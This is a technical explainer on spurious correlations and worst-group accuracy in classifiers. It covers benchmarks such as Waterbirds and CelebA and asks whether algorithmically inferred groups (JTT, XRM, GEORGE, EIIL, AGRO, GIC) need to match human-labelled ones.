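# Must automatically inferred groups match human-defined categories when robustness methods are judged?

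## What are the groups, and how is a robustness method scored with them?

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled training examples to assign a label to an input, such as the kind of bird in a photograph. A feature that does not define the label often appears with it in most of those examples, as water does in photographs of ducks. This link is called a spurious correlation, and the feature is called a spurious attribute. A classifier that relies on the correlation does well on typical examples but badly on exceptions, such as a duck in a forest.

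Researchers have proposed many training methods, called robustness methods, to prevent this. They usually judge a method by dividing the data into groups and checking how well the classifier does on its worst group. In the common benchmarks, people defined the groups, either directly or by writing rules. Some robustness methods instead use an algorithm to find groups, which do not always match the human-defined ones. Researchers have not settled whether that mismatch should count against a method.

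### Waterbirds and its four groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the standard example, an image dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds (all other species). The background doesn't affect the correct label, but in the training set 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

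That leaves 3,498 training images of landbirds on land and 1,057 of waterbirds on water, but only 184 of landbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land. A program that ignored the bird and answered from the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 images right (95%) and the other 240 wrong.

Those four sets of images are the groups. Formally, a group is a pair

$$g = (y, a),$$

where $y$ is the label and $a$ is the value of the spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups. The ones in which the correlation fails, here the 184 and the 56, are minority groups. The definition leaves open which attribute to use. Somebody has to notice the background and decide that it should not matter.

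### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Write $A_g$ for the share of group $g$ that a classifier labels correctly, $n_g$ for the number of examples in the group and $n$ for the total. Then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n} A_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} A_g.$$

The two can differ widely. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy on each Waterbirds group of a classifier trained in the ordinary way. Combining these accuracies with the training counts gives the following.

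| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 72.95% | 99.3% | 72.44 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.04% | 96.3% | 21.23 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.84% | 73.3% | 2.81 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.17% | 72.6% | 0.85 |

The contributions add up to an average accuracy of 97.3%, while the worst-group accuracy is 72.6%. The average would have fallen by less than one point even if the classifier had misclassified every waterbird on land, the smallest group.

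The weights in this sum are a choice. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between land and water in the test set, making it more even than the training set, because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few images to measure. To report an average, they weighted each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. Without that weighting, the same classifier would score about 85% or 86% on the test images. Worst-group accuracy is the minimum over a list of groups, so it depends on which groups are listed and not on the weights.

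### Two training objectives

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the model settings $\theta$ with the smallest average loss, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th training input and $y_i$ is its label. Since 95% of Waterbirds images fit the pattern, a model can greatly lower this average by using the background.

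Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, replaces the average over examples with a maximum over groups:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the $n_g$ training examples in group $g$.

Sagawa and colleagues use the maximum because future data might mix the groups in any proportion, and they want a model that performs well even under the worst mixture. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the loss on the worst group, and reducing the largest group loss is enough. Under this objective, the 56 waterbirds on land can count for more than the 3,498 landbirds on land when the model does worse on the smaller group.

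However, a method can score poorly because of its training settings even when its groups are exactly the ones in the test. A large neural network can fit all its training examples almost perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the maximum group loss is no more useful for guiding training than the average. In a face-recognition task that Sagawa and colleagues also used, ERM and Group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with standard training. With a much stronger penalty on large model weights, which prevents the perfect fit, Group DRO rose to 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%.

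### Four more benchmarks, and who fixed their groups

That face task comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 162,770 training images. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Sagawa and colleagues took both from the dataset's annotations. The training set has 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men, 71,629 non-blond women and 66,874 non-blond men. Liu and colleagues count non-blond women as a minority group because they go against the link between women and blond hair, even though they are the largest of the four groups.

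In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions often used negation, so negation words became a spurious attribute. A keyword rule assigns examples to groups by whether the second sentence contains *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*. A second sentence that contains "not" but none of those four words counts as having no negation.

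CivilComments is a dataset of online comments used to train models to detect toxic ones, roughly those rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a conversation. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, asked crowd raters which genders, religions, races and other identities each comment mentioned. Most robustness papers use the version from *WILDS* (2020), a suite of benchmarks for data that changes between training and use. This version has 16 groups, a toxic and a non-toxic one for each of eight identities. The groups overlap because a comment can mention two identities, and they leave out comments that mention none.

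Coloured MNIST is a simulation from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a paper on learning predictors that stay valid when circumstances change. A program labels images of handwritten digits 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, flips a quarter of the labels at random, then colours each image red or green based on its final label. Environments are parts of the data in which what truly predicts the label stays the same but the spurious correlations differ. The colour disagrees with the label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. Because of the flipped labels, even a model that recognised every digit would score only 75%.

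The phrase "human-labelled groups" covers different kinds of labels. The Waterbirds group labels are correct by construction because the dataset's makers chose each background category, while the CivilComments labels are majority votes about what a comment refers to. For CivilComments, *WILDS* also merged Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other religious identities into "other religions" and dropped the mental illness category so that every group would have at least 500 examples. *WILDS* warns that some groups may be harder to classify, for instance where raters disagree more about what is toxic. A low worst-group accuracy therefore does not prove that the classifier relies on a spurious correlation.

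Liu and colleagues compared ERM and Group DRO on the four benchmarks other than coloured MNIST. In each, ERM did worst on a group that makes up about 1% of the training data.

| Benchmark | Worst group under ERM | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 72.6% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 95.6% | 47.2% | 88.9% |
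| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with negation | 82.4% | 67.9% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments mentioning Christians | 92.6% | 57.4% | 69.9% |

In the CivilComments row, Liu and colleagues trained group DRO on different groups from the 16 they scored it on, even though they had human labels. Group DRO in its usual form needs groups that do not overlap, so they trained it on four simpler ones: toxic or non-toxic comments, with or without a mention of any identity.

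### Inferring the groups, and where human labels still enter

Group DRO needs a group label $g_i$ for every training example. Methods without those labels commonly work in two stages. In the inference stage, an algorithm assigns each training example to an inferred group $\hat g_i$, using clues such as the mistakes of an ERM model. In the training stage, a robust training method, called the downstream algorithm, uses $\hat g_i$ in place of $g_i$. It can be Group DRO or a simpler method, such as showing the model examples from small groups more often.

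Removing the human labels from the training set does not remove them from the experiment. They can enter at three points.

The downstream algorithm uses group labels during training to identify which examples belong together. Papers often call a method that has these labels an oracle, which describes the information it received. Liu and colleagues make the further assumption that Group DRO is an upper bound on what methods without the labels can reach.

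At validation, human group labels help researchers choose between versions of a model. Researchers hold back part of the data, try various settings, and keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy on that part. Liu and colleagues do this, as does *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024), although neither uses human group labels on the training data. Validation sets are smaller than training sets, so labeling them costs less, but the labels can change the final scores a great deal. Liu and colleagues concede that somebody must still know about the spurious correlation to define the groups.

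At test time, human labels define the score. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with eight others in a table that shows whether each one uses group labels in training and in validation. The table has no column for testing, where every method would have the same entry.

### The puzzle

The usual argument for inferring groups is that human labelling has drawbacks. Han and Zou call group labelling "expensive, labor-intensive, and human-biased". CivilComments supports at least the claim about expense. Borkan and colleagues had raters check 450,000 of its nearly 2 million comments for identities, and they state that their list of identities is not comprehensive. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added 1,551,515 comments without identity labels to the benchmark and could not sort them into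 groups. *WILDS* had suggested inferring groups for such comments and then running Group DRO.

Yet the final score runs over the human groups. A method of this kind trains on

$$\max_{\hat g \in \hat{\mathcal G}} \; (\text{loss on } \hat g) \qquad \text{and reports} \qquad \min_{g \in \mathcal G} \; A_g,$$

where $\hat{\mathcal G}$ is the set of inferred groups and $\mathcal G$ the set that people defined. If the human labels are biased, so is the score. If they are partial, the score misses whatever they leave out. None of the 16 CivilComments groups concerns age or disability, so a classifier could handle comments about old or disabled people badly and lose nothing for it, unless those comments happened to mention one of the eight identities as well.

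Many papers also compare the inferred groups directly with the human-defined ones. Han and Zou report the share of their inferred minority group that belongs to the human-defined one (precision) and the share of the human-defined one that they found (recall). Garg and colleagues aim to discover hidden groups without group labels, but they also cite as evidence of success that the "hard" branches of their model caught 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men. This agreement is a different measurement from worst-group accuracy. A method can infer groups that no annotator would have drawn and still produce a classifier that does well on the annotators' groups.

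There are three positions one could take on this.

One view is that inferred groups must match the human-defined ones. The score is computed over the human groups, so on this view a method should recover them, and any departure is an error that will lower accuracy. Han and Zou start from a similar view. They observe that methods with inferred labels perform worse than those with human labels, and conclude that inference should become more precise. If they are right, worst-group accuracy should rise and fall with how closely the inferred groups match the human ones.

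The opposite position is that only the final accuracy counts, so nobody needs to examine the inferred groups once training is over. An early experiment by Sagawa and colleagues gives this some support. They ran Group DRO on CelebA with deliberately inexact groups, replacing gender with whether the person wore lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracy on the original four was 78.9%, against 86.7% with the exact groups and 37.8% for ERM, so the inexact groups kept more than four fifths of the gain. But lipstick correlates closely with gender, so the result is only weak evidence about groups that have no such connection to the human ones. The position also depends on human groups, because the final accuracy is measured on them, and anyone who rejects human labels as a standard for the inferred groups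 has to explain why those labels are good enough for the test.

The remaining position is that the answer depends on the purpose. A biologist counting birds in camera images needs correct counts wherever the birds stand, and does not need the groups themselves. A moderation team that wants to show that its filter does not flag harmless comments for mentioning Muslims needs a group that corresponds to "comments mentioning Muslims". A cluster that matches nothing the team can name would not help, even if it improved accuracy. Garg and colleagues have this second kind of purpose in mind when they object that existing methods predict a class but give no insight into which subgroup an example belongs to. If this position is correct, the same mismatch between inferred and human-defined groups can be harmless in one application and a serious defect in another, and worst-group accuracy alone is not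 enough to distinguish the two cases.

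## How do methods find groups without labels?

An algorithm without human group labels still has the inputs, the class labels and any model it can train on them. Most methods exploit simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple, prominent features before complicated ones. In the benchmarks, the spurious attribute is usually the simpler feature. For example, a water background is easier to detect than the shape of a bird's bill. If a model relies on the background, its behaviour on an image depends on whether the background fits the label. The methods use the model's mistakes, internal features or loss to infer whether it fits.

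### The mistakes of a briefly trained model

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, uses the mistakes directly. It trains an ERM model $\hat f_{\text{id}}$ for a limited number of passes through the data and collects the training examples that this model gets wrong:

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f_{\text{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}.$$

It then trains a second model on data in which each example in this error set $E$ appears many times per pass and every other example appears once. This splits the data into two groups, the errors and everything else.

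Training of the first model has to stop early because a large network eventually fits all its training examples, which would leave the error set empty. On Waterbirds, the second model's worst-group accuracy was high when the first had trained for 40 to 60 passes, and lower when the first had trained for much less or much more. Liu and colleagues use the human-labelled validation set to choose when to stop.

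### How much of an error set is minority data?

Garg and colleagues derive the share of minority examples in an error set from one assumption. They assume that the model has learned the spurious attribute $a$ instead of the label $y$, so that its prediction equals $a$ with probability $1-e$ in every group, where $e$ is small. Let $r$ be the share of training examples in which $a$ agrees with $y$.

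For a majority example, $a = y$, so the model errs only when its prediction differs from $a$. This has probability $e$. For a minority example, $a \neq y$, so the model errs when its prediction equals $a$. This has probability $1-e$. Majority errors then make up $e\,r$ of the whole dataset and minority errors $(1-e)(1-r)$, which gives

$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-e)(1-r)}{e\,r + (1-e)(1-r)}.$$

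For Waterbirds, $r = 0.95$. With $e = 0.02$, the minority share of the error set is $0.049 / (0.019 + 0.049)$, or about 72%. The model misclassifies about 235 of the 240 minority images and 91 of the 4,555 majority images. Although the method is working as intended, over a quarter of the error set is majority data, because there are 19 majority images for every minority image. The minority share drops quickly as the model becomes less consistent, to 50% at $e = 0.05$ and 32% at $e = 0.10$.

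Real error sets can match the human groups less closely than this. Liu and colleagues measured how common each group is in JTT's error set relative to the training data, a ratio they call enrichment. Multiplying each group's enrichment by its share of the training data gives the approximate make-up of the error set.

| Group | Share of training set | Enrichment | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|
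| Landbird on land | 72.95% | 0.02 | 1% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.04% | 2.40 | 53% |
| Landbird on water | 3.84% | 6.97 | 27% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.17% | 15.92 | 19% |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, a majority group. The model erred far more often on this group than on the other majority group, although the formula assumes equal error rates for the two. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the waterbird label is rare, applying to only 23% of the training images.

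In CelebA, too, blond women fit the correlation between women and blond hair but make up about three quarters of the error set. Non-blond women go against the correlation, yet they are almost absent from the error set, and ERM classifies 95.1% of them correctly.

When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so these images helped even though they might look like contamination. When they instead replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same human-defined group, accuracy barely changed, at 86%. In this experiment, the proportions of the groups mattered much more than the choice of individual images.

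### Sorting images with a tree

The neural classification trees of Garg and colleagues use the same signal more than once and build the partition into the classifier. The tree begins with one node per class, and each training image starts at the node for its label. After one to three passes of training in most cases, each image moves to one of two child nodes:

$$\ell^{(t+1)} = 2\,\ell^{(t)} + d^{(t)}.$$

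Here $\ell^{(t)}$ is the index of the image's node in round $t$, and $d^{(t)}$ is 0 if the network chose that node for the image and 1 otherwise. Suppose landbirds start at node 0 and waterbirds at node 1. Correctly classified landbirds go to node 0 of the next level, the "easy" landbird node, and misclassified ones go to node 1, the "hard" one. Correctly classified waterbirds go to node 2 and misclassified ones to node 3. The network then trains to choose among these four nodes, and another round can split them into eight.

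A new image has no label to check against. The network scores all the final nodes, called leaves, and the highest score determines both the class and the branch. An image that reaches a hard leaf resembles training images that an earlier version of the network got wrong, but it may still be classified correctly.

Garg and colleagues report capture rates, the share of each human-defined group that reaches a given leaf. The rates below are for a tree with four leaves, averaged over five runs.

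| Human-defined group | Leaf of its own class | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | Easy | 92.3% |
| Landbird on water | Hard | 82.2% |
| Waterbird on water | Easy | 89.5% |
| Waterbird on land | Hard | 74.4% |
| Non-blond man | Easy | 85.1% |
| Non-blond woman | Hard | 28.7% |
| Blond woman | Easy | 74.2% |
| Blond man | Hard | 73.3% |

A leaf can capture most of a small group and still contain mostly other images, so these capture rates don't establish strong agreement, even though all but the one for non-blond women are high. The easy leaf misses 7.7% of landbirds on land. If all of those images went to the hard landbird leaf, in data with the training set's proportions that leaf would hold about 269 landbirds on land and only 151 on water. The true number on land may be lower, since some could go to the waterbird leaves. Garg and colleagues themselves warn that under severe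 class imbalance, a small rate of misrouting can let easy examples outnumber the real minority in a hard branch.

They also state that the routing fails if the minority examples are easy to learn. The separation is weaker on a dataset of skin photographs than on Waterbirds. Many of the harmless lesions in these photographs appear next to a coloured patch, which a model can use as a shortcut. The easy leaf captured 99.7% of the harmless lesions with a patch, but the hard leaf captured only 47.3% of those without one.

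### Held-out mistakes and flipped labels

A model's mistakes on its training data can be a misleading signal for finding groups, since it may classify a waterbird on land correctly only because it has memorised that photograph. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt et al., 2024) introduced cross-risk minimization (XRM), which avoids this problem by using a model's predictions on examples it has not trained on.

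XRM splits the training data at random into two halves and trains one of two "twin" networks on each. Every training example is then held out from one twin, meaning that this twin does not train on it. At each step, XRM looks at the held-out twin's prediction and may replace the example's label with it. If $p$ is the probability that the twin assigns to its predicted class and $C$ is the number of classes, the probability of replacement is

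$$P(\text{flip}) = \left(p - \frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1}.$$

The subtraction makes the flip probability zero when the twin's confidence is at chance level ($p = 1/C$), and the factor makes it one when $p = 1$. With two classes, the flip probability simplifies to $2p - 1$, so a confidence of 60% gives 20%, and 95% gives 90%. If the prediction matches the current label, the replacement changes nothing.

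Suppose one twin has started to rely on water and classifies a held-out landbird on water as a waterbird with 95% confidence. XRM will probably change that image's label to "waterbird". The other twin, which trains on the image, then has one more example pairing water with that label, so it comes to rely more on water too. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". XRM deliberately makes the twins worse classifiers because an ordinary ERM model would get many minority images right, which would leave the spurious correlation diluted in both parts of the partition. Ideally, the twins misclassify all the minority images and no others.

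After training, a "cross-mistake" rule assigns each example to one of two environments:

$$e(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if either twin misclassifies } x, \\ 0 & \text{if both twins classify } x \text{ correctly.} \end{cases}$$

Combining the two environments with the class labels gives four groups on Waterbirds. The rule also works on validation data, which neither twin was trained on.

Pezeshki and colleagues choose the twins' training settings without human group labels. They pick the settings that leave the most flipped labels at the end of training, and discard the rare runs in which the twins misclassify an entire class. On Waterbirds, almost all the flipped labels were in the two minority groups.

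XRM treats whatever the twins learn fastest as spurious, and this can be wrong. Pezeshki and colleagues compared two versions of coloured MNIST in which colour agreed with the label 85% of the time and digit shape 75% in the pooled training data. Because these statistics were the same, no method could distinguish the two versions using the training data alone. Shape stayed reliable at test time in the first version, and colour did in the second. Group DRO with XRM's environments scored 71% in the first version but only 57% in the second, where ERM reached 85%.

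### Clusters of learned features

A model's internal features can reveal differences between examples that its predictions do not. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues propose GEORGE, a method that looks for groups in these features. It trains an ERM model, takes the second-to-last layer's activations for every training image and compresses them to fewer dimensions. It then clusters the images within each class and uses the clusters as the groups for Group DRO.

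The clustering step favors compact clusters that lie far apart. GEORGE automatically chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette score, a standard measure of these two properties. Ordinary clustering methods often missed small clusters, on which accuracy was frequently poor. GEORGE therefore also tries a finer clustering, keeps the small clusters it identifies as real, and discards the rest.

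Sohoni and colleagues give a reason to expect useful clusters. The model's answer depends only on its features, so if two subgroups of a class had identical features, the model would do equally well on both. If it does much worse on one, their features must differ, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the easier the subgroups should be to separate. This does not guarantee that a cluster will contain only one subgroup.

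In practice, the clusters contained most of each minority group but mixed it with many other images. In every run on Waterbirds, some cluster contained at least 95% of the waterbirds on land, but its precision, the share of its images that belonged to that group, could be as low as 15%. The lower limits on these two figures were 93% and 30% for landbirds on water, and 90% and 13% for blond men. All three precision limits exceed the group's 5% or 6% share of its class, but they allow most of the cluster to come from the majority.

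GEORGE also separated cases that the human labels grouped together. In 60% of runs on the skin photographs, it split the harmless lesions without a coloured patch into two clusters. In one cluster, 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with fewer than 7% in the other. The split reflects a medical difference, but it lowers measured agreement with the human labels. The best single cluster recovered only about 60% of the "no patch" group, whereas the two clusters together matched it with at least 99% precision and recall.

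### Searching for the partition that does most damage

JTT, XRM and GEORGE train a model and then divide the data by a fixed rule. Other methods search over possible partitions for one with a particular effect. For example, Han and Zou's GIC looks for an attribute whose link with the label changes between two datasets.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, began with the condition that invariant learning tries to satisfy. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the features that a model extracts from an input. They are invariant across two environments if the same features always imply the same expected label:

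$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_2] \quad \text{for every } h.$$

Invariant learning normally takes the environments as given and looks for features that meet the condition. Creager and colleagues' method, EIIL, first does the opposite. It fixes the features of a reference model, usually one trained with ERM, and looks for environments that violate the condition as strongly as possible. Each training example $i$ gets a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and EIIL adjusts these probabilities to maximize

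$$\left\lVert \nabla_{w} \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} q_i(e) \, \ell(w\,\Phi(x_i), y_i) \right\rVert_{w=1},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $w$ is a number that multiplies the model's output. The gradient measures how much the loss in an environment would change if the model became slightly more or less confident.

When a model classifies coloured digits by colour, ordinary training fits its confidence to the whole dataset, so a random split into two environments produces gradients near zero. Both gradients are large if one environment contains the images whose colour matches their label and the other contains the rest, because more confidence would lower the loss in the first and less confidence would lower it in the second. EIIL then passes the environments to a downstream algorithm such as Group DRO.

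Creager and colleagues prove that this split, by whether the label and the spurious attribute agree, violates the condition as much as possible when the reference model uses only the spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, it would group landbirds on water with waterbirds on land, although the human-labelled groups keep them apart. Putting all examples of one class in one environment and all examples of the other class in the second violates the condition just as much, because the expected label then differs as much as it can for every value of the features. The gradient search was slow on CivilComments, so Creager and colleagues instead sorted examples by confidence and label. This separated the examples the reference model got wrong from those it got right, as JTT does.

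EIIL's result depends heavily on the reference model. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in coloured MNIST. When they flipped the usual 25%, colour predicted the training label better than shape did, so ERM learned colour and EIIL found useful environments. EIIL failed when they flipped fewer than 10%, because shape was then the better predictor and ERM learned shape. When they programmed the reference model to use only colour, EIIL worked well at every share of flipped labels.

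Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022), in *AGRO*, let the groups change while the classifier trains. Their method uses two networks with opposite goals. A "grouper" with settings $\phi$ gives each example $i$ a probability $P_{ig}$ of belonging to group $g$, and a classifier with settings $\theta$ tries to do well on the resulting groups. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\phi} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{\sum_i P_{ig}(\phi)\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i P_{ig}(\phi)},$$

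where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the classifier's loss on example $i$. The fraction is the average loss in group $g$. The networks take turns: the classifier updates its settings to lower the worst group's loss, then the grouper changes the groups to raise it. The full method gives extra weight to several of the worst groups instead of only one.

If the grouper could assign examples freely, it could maximize the worst-group loss by isolating the single example with the highest loss, which might simply be mislabeled. AGRO makes this harder by requiring the grouper to compute its assignments from features of the examples and by limiting the weight a small group can receive. The grouper's inputs are the example's label, class probabilities from ERM models that did not train on the example, and features from a pretrained network before and after training on the task.

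The grouper can also fail in the opposite way. If it starts from random assignments, it can put every example in the same group, which makes the worst-group loss equal to the average loss used in ERM. AGRO therefore starts from the clusters produced by DOMINO, an existing tool that groups examples using both a model's features and its errors. Some of AGRO's final groups involved correlations that the benchmarks do not label, such as antonyms in contradictory sentence pairs, and people could often identify a group's members.

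### What the objectives leave out

How well the inferred groups agree with annotators' groups depends on the attribute the annotators recorded. None of these methods uses that attribute to divide the training data. The error-set formula includes it, but only to analyse a set the algorithm has already produced.

If Waterbirds labelled its four background types separately instead of merging them into water and land, it would have eight human-labelled groups instead of four. Scores for agreement with those groups could change even though the images had not. GEORGE, AGRO, XRM and the classification trees would still produce the same partition from the same images, class labels and random seed. JTT's partition could change indirectly because Liu and colleagues tune it with human-labelled validation groups, and so could EIIL's if someone tuned it the same way. This tuning rewards accuracy on the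 human-labelled groups, not overlap with them.

Inferred groups still commonly overlap heavily with human-defined ones because the recorded attribute is often one that a model learns early. When it is not, or when the model does well on a group that goes against the correlation, such as non-blond women, the inferred groups reflect the model's behavior rather than the human labels. They can also change with the random seed alone. GEORGE split the skin lesions by need for a biopsy in 60% of runs, although the data and human labels were the same in every run.

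Pezeshki and colleagues say explicitly that XRM does not aim to recover human environments. They ran it on the pooled art, cartoon and sketch images from PACS, a dataset of objects and animals in four visual styles, and held out the photographs for testing. XRM always makes two environments, so it could not have reproduced the three styles exactly. They measured agreement with normalized mutual information, which is 0 when one grouping gives no information about the other and 1 when the two match. It was 0.37 for houses, where 96.6% of the art images went to one environment and all the sketches to the other. It was 0.00 for dogs, because every dog image went to the same environment. A random split would also score about zero, as would a consistent split by a feature unrelated to style, such as the direction the dog faces, so the score alone cannot distinguish these three cases.

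## What do consistent but human-unlike groups look like?

Inferred groups can differ from the human labels and still follow a rule that a person would recognise. Han and Zou examined the errors of their own method, GIC (group inference via data comparison), and report that it tends to group images with similar content even where the human labels separate them. They call this property semantic consistency and argue that it can help train a more robust classifier than exact human labels would.

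### Comparing two datasets

Like invariant learning, GIC relies on the fact that a spurious correlation can change between datasets. It therefore needs a second dataset, the comparison data, whose group proportions differ from those of the training data.

A neural network first turns each image into a list of features $z$. A one-layer classifier with settings $w$ then uses $z$ to predict a value $\hat y_s$ of the spurious attribute, such as "land" or "water". Ideally, $w$ would maximize

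$$I(y^{tr}; \hat y_s^{tr}) + \gamma \, \mathrm{KL}\!\left( P(y^{tr} \mid \hat y_s^{tr}) \,\Vert\, P(y^{c} \mid \hat y_s^{c}) \right),$$

where $tr$ marks the training data and $c$ the comparison data. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the predicted attribute reveals about the label, and is zero if the two are unrelated. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the link between attribute and label differs between the datasets, and is zero if the link is the same in both. The weight $\gamma$ was 10 for the image datasets. Each training example's inferred group is the pair $(y, \hat y_s)$.

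Coloured MNIST shows why the objective favours the spurious attribute. In Han and Zou's version, colour agrees with the label in 80% of the training images and about 50% of the comparison images. Because a quarter of the labels are flipped, digit shape agrees with the label in 75% of both. With natural logarithms, the two candidate attributes have these values:

| Candidate attribute | Mutual information | KL divergence | Objective with $\gamma = 10$ |
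|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.19 | 0.19 | 2.12 |
| Digit shape | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |

Mutual information alone would favour colour only slightly. The comparison data makes the difference large.

Mutual information is hard to estimate, so the working version replaces it with the cross-entropy $H$, the usual loss for training a classifier, and minimizes

$$H(y^{tr}, \hat y_s^{tr}) - \gamma \, \mathrm{KL}\!\left( P(y^{tr} \mid \hat y_s^{tr}) \,\Vert\, P(y^{c} \mid \hat y_s^{c}) \right).$$

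Lowering the cross-entropy raises a lower bound on the mutual information. But a classifier that minimized the cross-entropy would predict the label, so the predicted attribute would equal $y$ for every training example and the inferred minority groups would be empty. The KL term discourages this, and so do the simplicity of the one-layer classifier and its short training of 5 to 20 passes. Han and Zou note that GIC becomes inference with an ordinary ERM model if $\gamma$ is zero or the two datasets have the same group proportions.

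CelebA comes close to that case. In the training data, 24.2% of women and 2.0% of men are blond, compared with 25.2% and 2.2% in the comparison data. Even a perfect gender classifier would have a KL divergence of about 0.0002, roughly a thousandth of the value for colour in coloured MNIST. GIC's "gender" attribute must therefore come mostly from training on hair-colour labels.

To see how much the difference in proportions matters, Han and Zou used human group labels to build four comparison sets for CelebA. The set most similar to the training data had 139 blond men among more than 16,000 images, and the most different had 2,874 images in each of the four groups. The final classifier's worst-group accuracy rose as the difference grew. Results varied more from run to run with the most similar set. Han and Zou think that in this case the KL term does not steer GIC towards the spurious attribute,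 but that GIC usually learns it anyway because models tend to pick up spurious features early.

### Comparison data without labels

The main experiments use the benchmark's validation set as the comparison data. It could also be unlabelled test images, or a resample of the training data with equal numbers of images that an ERM model gets right and wrong. Minority images make up an unusually large share of the mistakes, so the resample has different group proportions from the original training data.

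If the comparison images have no class labels, GIC cannot calculate how the attribute relates to the label there. It compares the images' features instead, using

$$\mathrm{KL}\!\left( P(z^{tr} \mid \hat y_s^{tr}) \,\Vert\, P(z^{c} \mid \hat y_s^{c}) \right).$$

Han and Zou prove that this quantity is never larger than the original KL term, so raising it guarantees that the original term is at least as large. The proof assumes that the features have the same distribution in both datasets once the label and the attribute are fixed. For example, landbirds on water must look alike in both datasets. The images that GIC assigns to "water" can then differ between the datasets only in their mix of landbirds and waterbirds. The proof also assumes that the label and the attribute are independent given the features.

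The guarantee can fail if these assumptions are wrong. If the comparison photographs came from another camera, their features could differ for reasons unrelated to the groups, and GIC could misidentify that difference as a spurious attribute. When the assumptions are reasonable, the advantage of unlabelled data is its quantity. On coloured MNIST, GIC inferred colour better from 3,000 to 10,000 unlabelled comparison images than from 10 to 1,000 labelled ones.

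### Which images GIC misplaces

Han and Zou examined images for which GIC's predicted attribute differed from the human label. They describe a visual pattern for each direction of error.

| Dataset | Human label | GIC's prediction | Share of errors | Reported pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Woman | Man | 91.7% | Short hair, or hair hidden by a hat or other headgear |
| CelebA | Man | Woman | 8.3% | Long hair |
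| Waterbirds | Water | Land | 71.3% | Trees, branches, green ponds or large reflections of trees |
| Waterbirds | Land | Water | 28.7% | Large blue areas |

The misplaced water scenes also include beaches and coastal cities, which contain both land and water. GIC's grouping of such scenes is understandable, because a person sorting photographs by overall appearance might well put a pond surrounded by trees with the forests.

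The percentages are shares of the errors, not error rates. Out of every 1,000 CelebA errors, 917 are women placed with men and 83 are men placed with women. The shares could be the same whether GIC misplaced 1% of all women or 20%. They also don't measure hair length. In their conference slides, Han and Zou label the 91.7% simply as women inferred as men, so the figure includes any misplaced women with long, visible hair.

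The shares show that the errors are uneven. CelebA's training set has 94,509 women and 68,261 men. If the shares describe that set, GIC was about eight times as likely to misplace a woman as a man. The same calculation for Waterbirds suggests it was about seven times as likely to misplace a water scene as a land scene.

Visual resemblance could explain this imbalance, but so could the cross-entropy term, which trains the predicted attribute to match unevenly distributed labels. About 85% of CelebA images are non-blond, which pushes uncertain cases towards "man", the attribute paired with non-blond hair. In Waterbirds, 77% of the birds are landbirds, which pushes uncertain cases towards "land". Most errors in both datasets go in the expected direction.

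### Why a misplaced image might help

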